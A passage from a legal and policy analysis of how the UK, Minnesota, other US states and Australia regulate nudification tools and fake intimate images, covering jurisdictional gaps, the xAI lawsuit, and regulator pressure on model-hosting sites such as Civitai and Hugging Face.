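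The maker of the same app would commit no tool offence in Northern Ireland, either now or under the amendment. Once creating an image becomes a crime there, prosecutors might charge the maker with helping a customer commit it. They would then have to prove that a customer had committed the crime and that the maker had knowingly helped, which is the kind of proof a tool offence is meant to make unnecessary.

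A general image editor that changes backgrounds, restores old photographs and follows written instructions may have a filter that often fails to stop requests for nudes. Being able to produce a nude does not by itself make the editor a nudification tool in England, because a reasonable person would probably think that the company supplies it for editing pictures. The answer could change without any change to the software if the company advertised the nudes, or learned that they had become the main attraction and left the filter as it was.

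The English offence does not require safeguards, so a company whose image editor falls outside it can leave its filter weak without breaking this law. But a company whose editor is covered would almost certainly lose its only realistic defence if its filter were weak.

The Scottish test would probably not cover the editor in either situation, because it depends on what the tool was principally designed to do, and popular misuse does not obviously change that. If the company adds a separate nude mode, a prosecutor could argue that the mode is itself a "digital tool" or "service" with only one purpose. This argument is stronger for an adapter trained to produce nudes, because the adapter is a separate file designed for that purpose, however general the underlying model is.

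If Scotland enacts its proposal as worded, it will close the gap for single-purpose apps but only partly for general services. I doubt many of those services would exploit the remaining gap.

 A large image company has customers everywhere and can more cheaply repair its filter than arrange its business around the Scottish border.

### A tool made in Glasgow or in Lyon

Like the offence on child abuse image-generators, the nudification offence also covers what UK nationals and UK companies do abroad. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does this by adding the offence to the list in section 72 of the 2003 Act, which applies only to acts outside the United Kingdom.

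A British developer who makes a single-purpose nudification app in Lyon commits the English offence, even if she never sells a copy and regardless of French law. If she makes the same app in Glasgow, neither section 72 nor section 66I applies to making it, because she acted inside the United Kingdom but outside England and Wales. A company registered in Edinburgh would likewise commit an offence if its Paris office built the app, but not if its head office did.

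This was probably unintentional. A rule about acts outside the UK makes sense if each part of the UK punishes the same crimes on its own territory, as all three jurisdictions will for child abuse image-generators, but it leaves a gap when only one of them has the offence. Parliament could have extended section 66I to acts elsewhere in the UK, but that would have come close to making criminal law for Scotland without the Scottish Parliament's consent.

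A French developer who lives in Lyon is outside section 72 altogether.

### Supplying customers in England

Most people who make these tools want others to use them, and a developer in Glasgow who sells to a customer in Leeds is in a much weaker legal position than one who only makes the app. English courts can try a crime even if part of it happened outside England. In *R v Sheppard*, a 2010 case about racially inflammatory material on an American server, the Court of Appeal applied the test of whether a substantial measure of the activities had taken place in England. It found the test was met because the defendants wrote, edited and uploaded the material there, and only the server was abroad.

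The Glasgow seller's case is nearly the reverse, since everything except the customer is outside England. An older decision, *R v Perrin* (2002), is more helpful to the prosecution. It concerned an obscene web page run through an American company. The Court of Appeal refused to limit prosecutions to places where the publisher had taken the major steps towards publication. Such a limit would have encouraged publishers to take those steps wherever the law was mildest.

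Supplying a tool differs from publishing a page, and no English court appears to have decided the point for section 66I. But the prosecution would have a good argument if the customer saw the seller's offer, paid and received the file in Leeds. A hosted service would raise much the same argument, because the customer receives the service in Leeds even if the computer running it is in Glasgow. The argument is weaker against someone in Glasgow who posts a free file on an international site and never deals with anyone in England.

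English prosecutors can also use the Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a person who encourages or assists a crime, believing that it might take place in England or Wales, can be guilty wherever they were at the time. This could apply to a seller who believes that English customers will use the app on photographs of women who have not agreed. But the penalty would be that of the creation offence, which is less serious than the offence of supplying a tool.

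If an English court does have jurisdiction, being in Scotland offers a seller little protection. Police can execute an English arrest warrant in Scotland without extradition, so the Glasgow seller is far easier to bring to court than a seller in Lyon. The gap mostly benefits people in Scotland or Northern Ireland who have no customers in England and Wales. A business that geoblocked those two countries would lose access to nearly nine-tenths of the UK population, but it could still sell to the rest of the world.

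There is no published evidence that a maker has moved to Scotland or Northern Ireland because of the ban, but the ban was only five months old in December, so it would be early to expect any. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) listed the ban among the government's achievements on 2 December but gave no number of prosecutions. Foreign suppliers who have never lived in Britain are a bigger problem for English police than British ones who might move, because they are already beyond the reach of section 72. The main way to restrict these foreign suppliers is through the duties that the Online Safety Act places on sites.

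### Asking someone elsewhere to make the image

People can get around a ban on creating fake nudes by asking someone abroad to make them. A man in Leeds, for example, can send a colleague's photograph to someone in a country where making a fake nude of her is legal. He hasn't created the image, and the person who has is outside the jurisdiction of the English police.

The requesting offence deals with this by making the request itself a crime. The man acts in Leeds, so an English court has jurisdiction over him whatever the law is where the maker lives. The Scottish Government describes this as the offence's purpose and proposes to copy it in two forms. The first would cover asking, in general or specific terms, for an image of a person who does not consent. The second would cover asking that an image, if created, include or leave out something in particular, so it would apply to a person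 who joins in someone else's plan and asks for a detail to be changed.

The Faculty of Advocates supported the offence for the same reason, mentioning overseas services in particular. It also wanted the law to cover platforms that knowingly help people make such requests, for example by treating those platforms as accomplices.

The requesting offence works across borders because it needs no agreement between the two jurisdictions and no matching foreign crime. However, the police have to identify the customer, and messages to a foreign maker may be hard to obtain without help from abroad. The offence also does not stop the maker from serving other customers, so it complements a tool offence but cannot replace one.

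A requesting offence protects people only against requests made from places that have enacted it. In December 2026, someone in Glasgow could have asked an acquaintance in Belfast for a fake nude of a neighbour without committing a requesting offence, and the acquaintance could have made it without committing a creation offence. If the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland carry out their plans, both the request and the creation will be crimes, even if it remains legal to supply the software from Belfast.

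## Minnesota's ban on nudification technology and the xAI lawsuit

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification tools outright, according to the policy tracker MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*. The law makes a company liable if a user creates a realistic fake nude with its service, regardless of what the company intended the service for. The English offence, by contrast, depends on a tool's apparent purpose.

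The governor signed the law on 7 May 2026 and it took effect on 1 August. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already sued to stop it. A federal appeals court suspended enforcement on 2 October, and no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as a process that alters or generates an image or video to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the identifiable person. "Intimate part" has the same meaning as in Minnesota's sexual assault law, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so an image can qualify without showing what most people would call nudity.

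The law prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image, and from nudifying an image on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. It places no duty on the user who makes the image.

The law exempts only tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment to control the output. This protects ordinary photo-editing software. The law does not mention artificial intelligence, so the exemption has to separate automated tools from manual ones.

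It is unclear how the exemption applies to an adapter that people download and run at home. A site could argue that only skilled users can get such a file working. But the definition concerns skill in shaping the image, and someone who has installed the software may only need to supply a photograph and click a button.

Minnesota's law applies even when the person pictured consents. It also imposes strict liability, so a company can break the law without knowing what its users are doing and despite having taken reasonable steps to prevent violations. The owner of a general image editor with a filter that usually stops requests for nudes would break the Minnesota law every time the filter failed, although the editor would probably fall outside the English offence.

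### The $500,000 penalty

News reports have given conflicting descriptions of the penalty. MPR News (2026) reported fines of $500,000 per violation, while FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* said the law allowed lawsuits for damages of "at least" that amount. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use", separate from a victim's damages.

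The mistaken claim that $500,000 is the minimum penalty may come from an earlier version of the bill, which the Minnesota House Research Department summarised as setting a penalty of "not less than $500,000". The department's later summary of the enacted law, *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), gives $500,000 as the maximum. A company would have faced penalties of at least $500 million for a thousand fake nudes under the earlier version. A court applying the enacted law could impose much less, up to a maximum of $500 million.

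The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek the penalty. People whose images a service has nudified can also sue it for up to three times their actual losses (including mental suffering), punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The statute gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction if either party lives in the state. On its face, it would let a Minnesotan sue over a picture that a user in Texas made with a California company's service.

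### What the courts have decided

xAI, now part of SpaceX, offers an image tool called Grok Imagine. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after a new editing feature became available. About 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. Legislators had also heard from three women whose images the same man had nudified, along with those of dozens of others. They passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate.

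xAI filed *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* against Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that any harm was not immediate (*Order*, 2026). Frank's order does not discuss free speech.

Frank then considered a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. Courts in that region weigh the challenger's chance of winning, the threat of irreparable harm to the challenger, the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. On 4 September he refused again, writing that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frank also found no proof that fines or lost business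 were likely soon. By then, xAI had modified its image tools for users in Minnesota.

Lateness was only one reason for the September ruling. Frank also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" because nobody disputed the harm from nudification. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

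xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider the challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI. However, the judges may simply have disagreed with Frank about the harm. The appeal was still under review in early November, when the legal scholar Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, wrote that it might settle what state of mind AI companies need for liability.

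xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI, though news reports describe the whole law as on hold. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than xAI had requested, Ellison can still enforce the law against other companies. An injunction against Ellison would not normally stop victims from bringing their own suits either.

### Free speech and strict liability

The First Amendment protects pictures as well as words. If a law singles out speech because of its content, the state usually has to satisfy strict scrutiny and prove that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. xAI argues for strict scrutiny. It also wants the court to strike down Minnesota's law as a whole, so it has to show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications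 compared with its legitimate ones.

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. Its objections, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets them out, are that the law goes much further. It covers pictures with no real nudity, such as a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. It makes no exception for journalism, art or medicine, or for adults who consent. It punishes companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. Existing laws against publishing the images, xAI argues, would restrict less speech.

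The state replies that xAI is supplying a tool, not speaking. It compares nudification technology to lock picks, whose sale a government can restrict without restricting the books sold in the same shop. The state also argues that xAI can't assert its users' rights, because xAI forbids them to make these images and has sued some of them for doing so. Ellison later moved to dismiss the whole case on similar grounds (MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026)).

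The state says that people can make lawful pictures in other ways, since a satirist can use manual editing software and a consenting adult can take a photograph. It also argues that laws against publication apply too late, because some images are hard to find and more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

The state's claim that its law is content-neutral looks weak, because a company's liability depends on whether a picture shows an intimate part of an identifiable person. Its argument about parody is also incomplete. The law exempts pictures too unrealistic to fool a reasonable person, but a parody that shows a politician without his shirt could be believable.

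However, the state has a stronger argument when it defends the law as a whole. In its complaint, xAI reports 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests in 2026 alone. The state says the complaint gives no comparable figures for lawful images.

Strict liability may be the law's biggest constitutional problem. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book if he did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such a penalty would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. An image company that is liable for every failure of its filter has a similar reason to block lawful pictures. After the Minnesota law took effect, xAI reported that it was moderating over 10% more image-editing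 prompts from the state, though that figure does not separate lawful requests from unlawful ones.

The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller does not write the books, whereas xAI's model produces the pictures and xAI can change it. Minnesota's law would probably be easier to defend if it included a defence for companies that took all reasonable steps, as in England.

### Section 230 and sites that host other people's tools

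Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides inconsistent state laws. Minnesota's law expressly leaves this protection intact.

Section 230 probably protects xAI less than it protects a site that hosts other people's files. Users supply the photograph and the instructions, but xAI's model generates the fake nude, so xAI would struggle to argue that the picture is entirely somebody else's information. Courts have barely tested this point for generative AI.

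A model-sharing site has a better argument, since its users made and uploaded the adapters. The UK's tool offences protect hosts only if they act promptly once they know what a file is. Section 230 has no such general condition. Minnesota could therefore find it easier to penalise a company for one failure of its own filter than an American site for hosting hundreds of nudification adapters. The state could still pursue the uploaders if it could identify them.

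xAI does not appear to have relied on section 230 when it asked for the injunction. The state's 39-page brief answers only First Amendment arguments. Musk's social media company, X Corp., had invoked section 230 against a different Minnesota law, on election deepfakes, but a federal judge ruled in December 2025 that it lacked standing to bring that challenge before the state had enforced the law (FindLaw).

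### How far one state can regulate a national service

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is an obvious objection to raise when one state regulates a service that people use nationwide.

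The Supreme Court made this objection less likely to succeed in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the pigs were raised. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. The Court rejected that argument and upheld the dismissal of their case. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and some doubted that judges could compare such different things.

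xAI does not appear to have used this argument for the injunction either, and it would face difficulties. Minnesota applies the same rule to local and outside companies. xAI also says that it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, so it can evidently comply there without changing Grok everywhere else. A pork producer cannot so easily change a pig after learning which state will buy it.

Private suits could raise a harder question about the law's reach outside Minnesota than the attorney general's penalties. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished California's law from one that directly regulated transactions between people with no connection to the state. If a Texan uses a Californian service to nudify a Minnesotan, the only obvious connection to Minnesota is that the victim lives there. A court would have to decide whether that is enough for Minnesota's law to apply, and the company could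 also argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over it.

In August, the US Department of Justice raised the same concern as a matter of policy. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department's filing argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department also warned of a patchwork of state regulations, according to Gizmodo, but it did not ask the judge to grant the injunction. Federal efforts to override state AI laws go well beyond this case.

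### Federal law and three other states

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of identifiable people without their consent. Further conditions apply, which differ for adults and children. Since May 2026, the law has also required many websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not ban making the images privately or supplying the software used to make them.

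Texas makes it a crime to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent. According to a First Amendment site run by Middle Tennessee State University, the owner of a nudification site or app may also owe damages if it knew that the person shown had not consented, or if it failed to remove an image promptly after a complaint. A separate Texas law forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful deepfakes, so it would rarely cover a general image editor.

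California's main laws on fake sexual images apply to people who disclose them. In 2025 the state extended civil liability to operators of services that make the images and to companies that knowingly help those services keep running. Florida has punished distribution of the images since 2022 and later made creating them a crime. It also requires platforms to remove them on request.

| | Supplying the tool | Creating an image without consent | Publishing it without consent |
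|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's 2026 law | Civil liability, even without knowledge | Covers the service, not the user | Not covered; a separate state law applies |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Not covered | Crime; platforms must remove images |
| Texas | Ban on AI systems made solely for unlawful deepfakes; some liability for site and app owners | Crime | Crime |
| California | Civil liability for deepfake pornography services and knowing helpers | Mainly covered when disclosure follows | Crime and civil liability |
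| Florida | No comparable ban | Crime | Crime; platforms must remove images |

These differences matter most to companies with general image tools. A company that tries to stop nudification but sometimes fails faces little risk under the Texas ban on single-purpose systems, but could owe large penalties in Minnesota. For an app made only to undress people in photographs, whether a state can find its owner matters more than the differences between these laws.

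### Whom Minnesota can reach

xAI changed its product before Minnesota had collected any penalty from it. The bill's Senate sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, said that it "simply requires" companies to turn their nudification functions off (Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law*). xAI says it did so for users in Minnesota. The company has American assets, lawyers and investors, and if a Minnesota court ordered it to pay, courts in other states would generally have to enforce the judgment. Moving to Texas would not help it while it continued to serve Minnesotans.

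Switching off a feature only in Minnesota does not fully protect Minnesotans. Someone in Wisconsin could still upload a Minnesotan's photograph, and only the company's ordinary rules and filters would then protect her. She might be able to sue under Minnesota's law, but she would first have to discover the resulting image and learn which service had made it.

An anonymous service abroad is much harder to reach. The attorney general would have to identify the owner, deliver the legal papers and obtain a judgment. If the owner had no assets in the United States, the state would then need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The state could also use the law's advertising ban to target these services indirectly, since many of them find customers through mainstream social media. It can act against promoters it can identify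 in the United States, but section 230 would probably protect the platforms that carry their advertisements.

There are no reports of penalties or successful suits under Minnesota's law, which was in force for only two months before the appeals court intervened. San Francisco has a longer record, having used California's law on unfair business practices in August 2024 to sue the operators of 16 popular nudification sites, several of them based abroad. By mid-2025, one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop, and ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. A local authority can therefore disrupt even foreign services, but a site that blocks only Californians remains available to people in Minnesota.

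## Sites that host models: responses to British and Australian regulators

A model-sharing site is usually easier to find than the people who use it. An uploader can post an adapter under a false name and never deal with anyone who downloads it, but the site has an owner, staff and often paying customers. One site can also supply models to every country. A regulator that gets the site to delete a file, or to stop serving the regulator's country, does not have to identify the uploader or request an extradition. Differences between the criminal laws of that country's states or nations also matter less, because the regulator's powers generally cover all of them.

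Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner both have powers over foreign sites. Since mid-2025, one large host has blocked access from the whole United Kingdom, another has changed its terms for users everywhere, and several nudification services have left Australia.

### Deepfake models on two sites

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* gives an idea of how much one host can distribute. It covers every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models and adapters. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, about 80% of them adapters, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The tag was used loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

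Not all of these models were nudification tools. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could judge a model's purpose only from what its uploader had written.

They also examined models on Civitai and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. They searched for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models. After discarding the little-used results, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Such models made up about 18% of the Civitai sample and 4% of the Hugging Face sample.

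Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai restricted the sample pictures that advertised a model, but did not clearly prohibit the model itself. These rules may partly explain the difference in numbers, although the sites also attract different users, and nearly 200 of these models had stayed up on Hugging Face despite its policy.

*Deepfakes on Demand* also provides some evidence that hosts can enforce a rule when they try. It found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic pictures of children, which the site banned outright. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Some uploaders may have hidden what their files were for, but the absence of such models still contrasts sharply with the 34,439 openly labelled celebrity models.

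Uploading was also concentrated in a few accounts. One had posted 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one. A host could remove many files by closing a few accounts, whereas the police would have to trace each account holder, who may well be abroad.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* cites a count that implies a similar number, about 33,000 files targeting real people. Neither figure shows how many files remained available after Civitai changed its rules in 2025.

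### When one nation's offence binds a site across the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers "user-to-user" services, including model-sharing sites, where people can come across content that other users have uploaded. A foreign site must comply if it has a significant number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. According to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), it must also comply if people in the UK can use it and its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and Ofcom can ask a court to order measures that disrupt a site's business.

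Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to a relevant offence, and defines an offence as one "under the law of any part of the United Kingdom". Content therefore qualifies if it amounts to a relevant offence in just one part of the UK. It can qualify even if nobody did anything with it inside the UK, so a site cannot rely on having its servers and uploaders abroad.

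On websites, this closes some of the gaps between the UK's criminal laws. People in Scotland can generally keep cartoon images of child abuse in private, but the images are still illegal content for a site's Scottish users, because possessing them is a crime in England. The English offences of creating and requesting fake intimate images will have a similar effect. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act makes these priority offences, for which sites have the heaviest duties. Sites will then have to keep such images from users in Scotland and Northern Ireland, whether or not creating them is a crime there.

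The rule is narrower for laws made in Scotland or Northern Ireland. An offence outside the Online Safety Act's priority list counts only if it has an individual victim and was created by a type of legislation listed in section 59. That section lists Acts of the UK Parliament and several kinds of secondary legislation, but it includes devolved secondary legislation only if a UK minister consented to it. It does not list Acts of the Scottish Parliament. If Scotland passes its proposed ban on nudification tools, the new offence would probably not count under the Online Safety Act until UK ministers added it to the priority list. They recently used that power to add cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm.

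### Whether a model file is content

It is harder to determine whether a forbidden tool is illegal content at all. The test in section 59 applies to content "consisting of certain words, images, speech or sounds", and an adapter is a file of numbers. The Act's general definition of content covers data of any description, which helps Ofcom, but a site could reply that section 59 is narrower.

If a court treated an adapter as content, one that generates child abuse images would easily qualify as illegal content once the new offences start, because possessing it will be a crime. A nudification adapter would be a harder case because possessing one is legal, so Ofcom would have to rely on the offence of supplying it (section 66I). Osborne Clarke's account of the new priority offences includes neither tool offence. If section 66I is not a priority offence, Ofcom would also have to identify an individual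 victim, which is simple for an adapter named after an actress but not for one that can undress anybody.

Ofcom may be able to act without settling whether the file itself is illegal. According to Ofcom's summary of the duties, sites must also manage the risk that people will use them to commit or facilitate a priority offence. Making a realistic image of child abuse is a priority offence, and an adapter trained for that purpose facilitates it. The same argument will apply to nudification adapters once creating the images is a priority offence. But this duty concerns the site's systems as a whole, so Ofcom would have to show that the site's precautions were inadequate, which is more work than identifying one illegal file.

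The tool offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protect hosts that do not know what a file is, which gives a site little reason to look. The Online Safety Act does give sites a reason to look, because it requires them to assess their risks in advance, before they know about a particular file.

Services that run a model for their customers fit the Act less well, because the customers may never see each other's content. Osborne Clarke describes a loophole for chatbots that don't connect users with one another, search multiple websites or generate pornography. A nudification service would normally fall outside this loophole because it generates pornography, but the Act's duties on publishers of pornography are mainly about keeping children out. The 2026 Act lets ministers extend the regime to illegal AI-generated content and to AI services that people use to commit priority offences (Wiggin's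 *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*). Such regulations would fit nudification services much better.

Ofcom has adapted its guidance more slowly than Parliament has passed new offences. At the end of June 2026 it was still working out what the new Act required. It had not made generative AI a specific risk factor for sites to consider, though its existing measures covered AI-made material that users share (Mishcon de Reya's *New priority offences under the Online Safety Act* (2026)). On 16 November it announced stronger rules on child abuse material for sites and apps in general (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026)).

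### Civitai leaves the United Kingdom

Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom before the tool offences came into force. The block began at 11:59pm UTC on 24 July 2025, just as the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect. The Slashdot user Shakes Fist reproduced the company's announcement in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*.

Civitai's main reason was the burden of compliance. It would have had to write two risk assessments, keep them up to date, check users' ages and expand its moderation, including to comply with Britain's law on extreme pornography. The company counted over 250 pages of statute and more than 3,000 pages of guidance, and said it had neither the lawyers nor the moderators to comply. It also feared fines and criminal liability for its managers. The shorter notice for British visitors, copied in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular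 platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, gives much the same reasons.

The cost argument is only partly convincing. Civitai itself estimated hundreds of hours of work and "tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees", which is not an enormous sum for a company backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The personal risk to its managers may have mattered more. Civitai also disclosed that it had met the Home Office several times to defend its AI-generated content, so it had reason to expect attention from British officials.

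Civitai had banned models of real people everywhere two months before it blocked British users, so it did not leave the UK to keep distributing them. The block therefore had little effect on those models, but it cut British users off from the site's many lawful ones. It also made the differences between English and Scottish law irrelevant, because Civitai treated the UK as a single territory.

In an update on its investigations, Ofcom (2025) said it was keeping sites that had restricted UK access on its watchlist. That makes sense, because a company can lift a block as easily as it imposed one. By then Ofcom had opened 21 investigations, into the providers of 69 sites and apps, and had fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to engage with it. A fine of that size is unlikely to do much to deter a foreign company that ignores the regulator altogether, even if Ofcom can collect it.

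### Australian offences against sharing and creating

Australian federal law makes it an offence to transmit sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, and some states have also made it an offence to create them. Bailie summarises four of these laws.

| | Conduct covered | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | Transmitting the material | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also created or altered it |
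| Victoria | Producing, distributing or threatening to distribute it | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Altering a real image or recording, creating a simulated one, or threatening to | 3 years |
| South Australia | Creating or distributing an AI-generated depiction, or threatening to distribute it | 2 years, or 1 year for threats |

The federal offence applies throughout the country, so nobody can avoid it by sending a picture from a different state. However, it covers only transmission. A man in Melbourne who runs an adapter on his own computer and shows nobody the result commits the Victorian offence but not the federal one. In a state without a creation offence, he would commit neither. The position is less clear if he uses a website, because the picture reaches him over the internet and a prosecutor might argue that somebody has transmitted it.

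A person who already lives in such a state benefits from this gap without doing anything, but few people would move between states to make pictures that they could never send to anyone. The state laws also differ in scope. South Australia's is specific to AI, while the New South Wales law applies whatever technology is used and also covers altered audio.

As Bailie describes them, none of the four laws covers supplying a nudification tool, so the regulator has to deal with companies that sell the service from abroad.

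### eSafety and the nudification services

The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, enforces mandatory codes and standards for online services under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. Courts can impose civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million on companies that break these rules. The codes are national and apply to services that Australians use, so eSafety does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime in a particular state.

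In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a company that ran three of the world's most popular nudification services. The services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australians and had featured in cases involving school students. The company had marketed options for "schoolgirl" images and for undressing "any girl", so it could not easily claim that it hadn't foreseen the services being used to make child abuse images. eSafety reported that the company had withdrawn all three services from Australia by November.

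The company was based in the United Kingdom, which at the time had no offence of supplying nudification tools. The Australian regulator, eSafety, had restricted the company before British prosecutors could charge it with that offence. Dual criminality was no obstacle because eSafety was not seeking extradition. It only had to make staying in the Australian market less attractive to the company than leaving. The result was limited, since the company announced no withdrawal from any other country.

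Further codes took effect in March 2026 to protect children from pornography and other age-restricted material. In May eSafety announced action against another major nudification service, which it said children could easily use. eSafety's *Notice directing compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), a formal direction from the same month, orders a provider whose name eSafety withheld to comply with one of these codes. On 26 June the commissioner said that three nudification services had left Australia after enforcement under these codes (Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026)). They were probably not the three that left in 2025, because eSafety had pursued those under different rules.

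Both sets of rules depend on harm to children, one through sexual images of children and the other through children's access to adult material. A service that reliably checked its customers' ages and refused pictures of minors might satisfy both and still make nude images of adult women without their consent. Most nudification services probably take neither precaution, which is why the rules have worked against them so far.

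In late 2025, eSafety said it was working with the government on reforms to restrict access to the tools themselves. Its actions in the first half of 2026 still relied on the codes, which suggests that no dedicated national ban was in force by then.

eSafety has reported which services withdrew, but not whether Australians made fewer fake nudes afterwards. Inman Grant expected the first withdrawal to have a "tangible impact" on the number of child victims. That is plausible for pupils who would try one well-known website and give up, but other services were still available six months later, when more enforcement was needed.

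### Hugging Face changes its terms

eSafety also approached Hugging Face, because Australians had downloaded models from it and used them to make child abuse material, some of it depicting real victims. Inman Grant compared such hosts to app stores, which act as gatekeepers for other people's software.

Hugging Face responded by changing its terms of service, as eSafety announced in November 2025. Every account holder must now take steps to reduce the risks of the models they upload, specifically to prevent people from using them to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Australian rules require Hugging Face to act if it learns that an uploader has broken this term, and eSafety can seek penalties if it does not.

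Hugging Face's terms in effect turned an Australian rule into a contractual obligation for uploaders around the world. An uploader in Texas or Lyon has no duty to obey eSafety but must follow those terms to keep an account. This avoids the usual problems of applying a national law abroad, and it also protects people in countries whose regulators have not acted.

The new term has two weaknesses. First, it does not cover fake nudes of adults, which are still governed by the site's older consent policy. Nearly 200 deepfake models in the Oxford sample had stayed online under that policy. Second, Hugging Face has to enforce the new term only once it learns of a breach, through users' reports or its own checks, so mislabelled adapters are a problem here too.

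### Payment companies and worldwide bans

Civitai went further in May 2025, when it announced a ban on models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company attributed the ban to pressure from payment processors and new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. Uploaders could no longer keep such a model on the site by showing respectable sample pictures when the model could produce much worse.

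The effect of the laws is hard to separate from that of payment companies, which have more leverage over a site than any single regulator does. A site can respond to a regulator by blocking users in that country and keeping the rest of its customers. But losing its card processor may cost it revenue everywhere, so pressure from a payment company gives it a reason to change its rules for all users.

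Payment rules affect the site more than its uploaders. The more than 34,000 celebrity models in *Deepfakes on Demand* had together earned only roughly $1,500 in tips, so most uploaders were evidently not posting them for money. They could post the same files on a free site that takes no card payments. A nudification service that sells subscriptions is more vulnerable to payment rules because it needs to charge its customers.

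Payment companies also do not have to follow a legislature's definitions. They can make a site remove lawful material along with the unlawful, and uploaders and users cannot challenge that decision in court as they could a regulator's.

### Licences that exclude a territory

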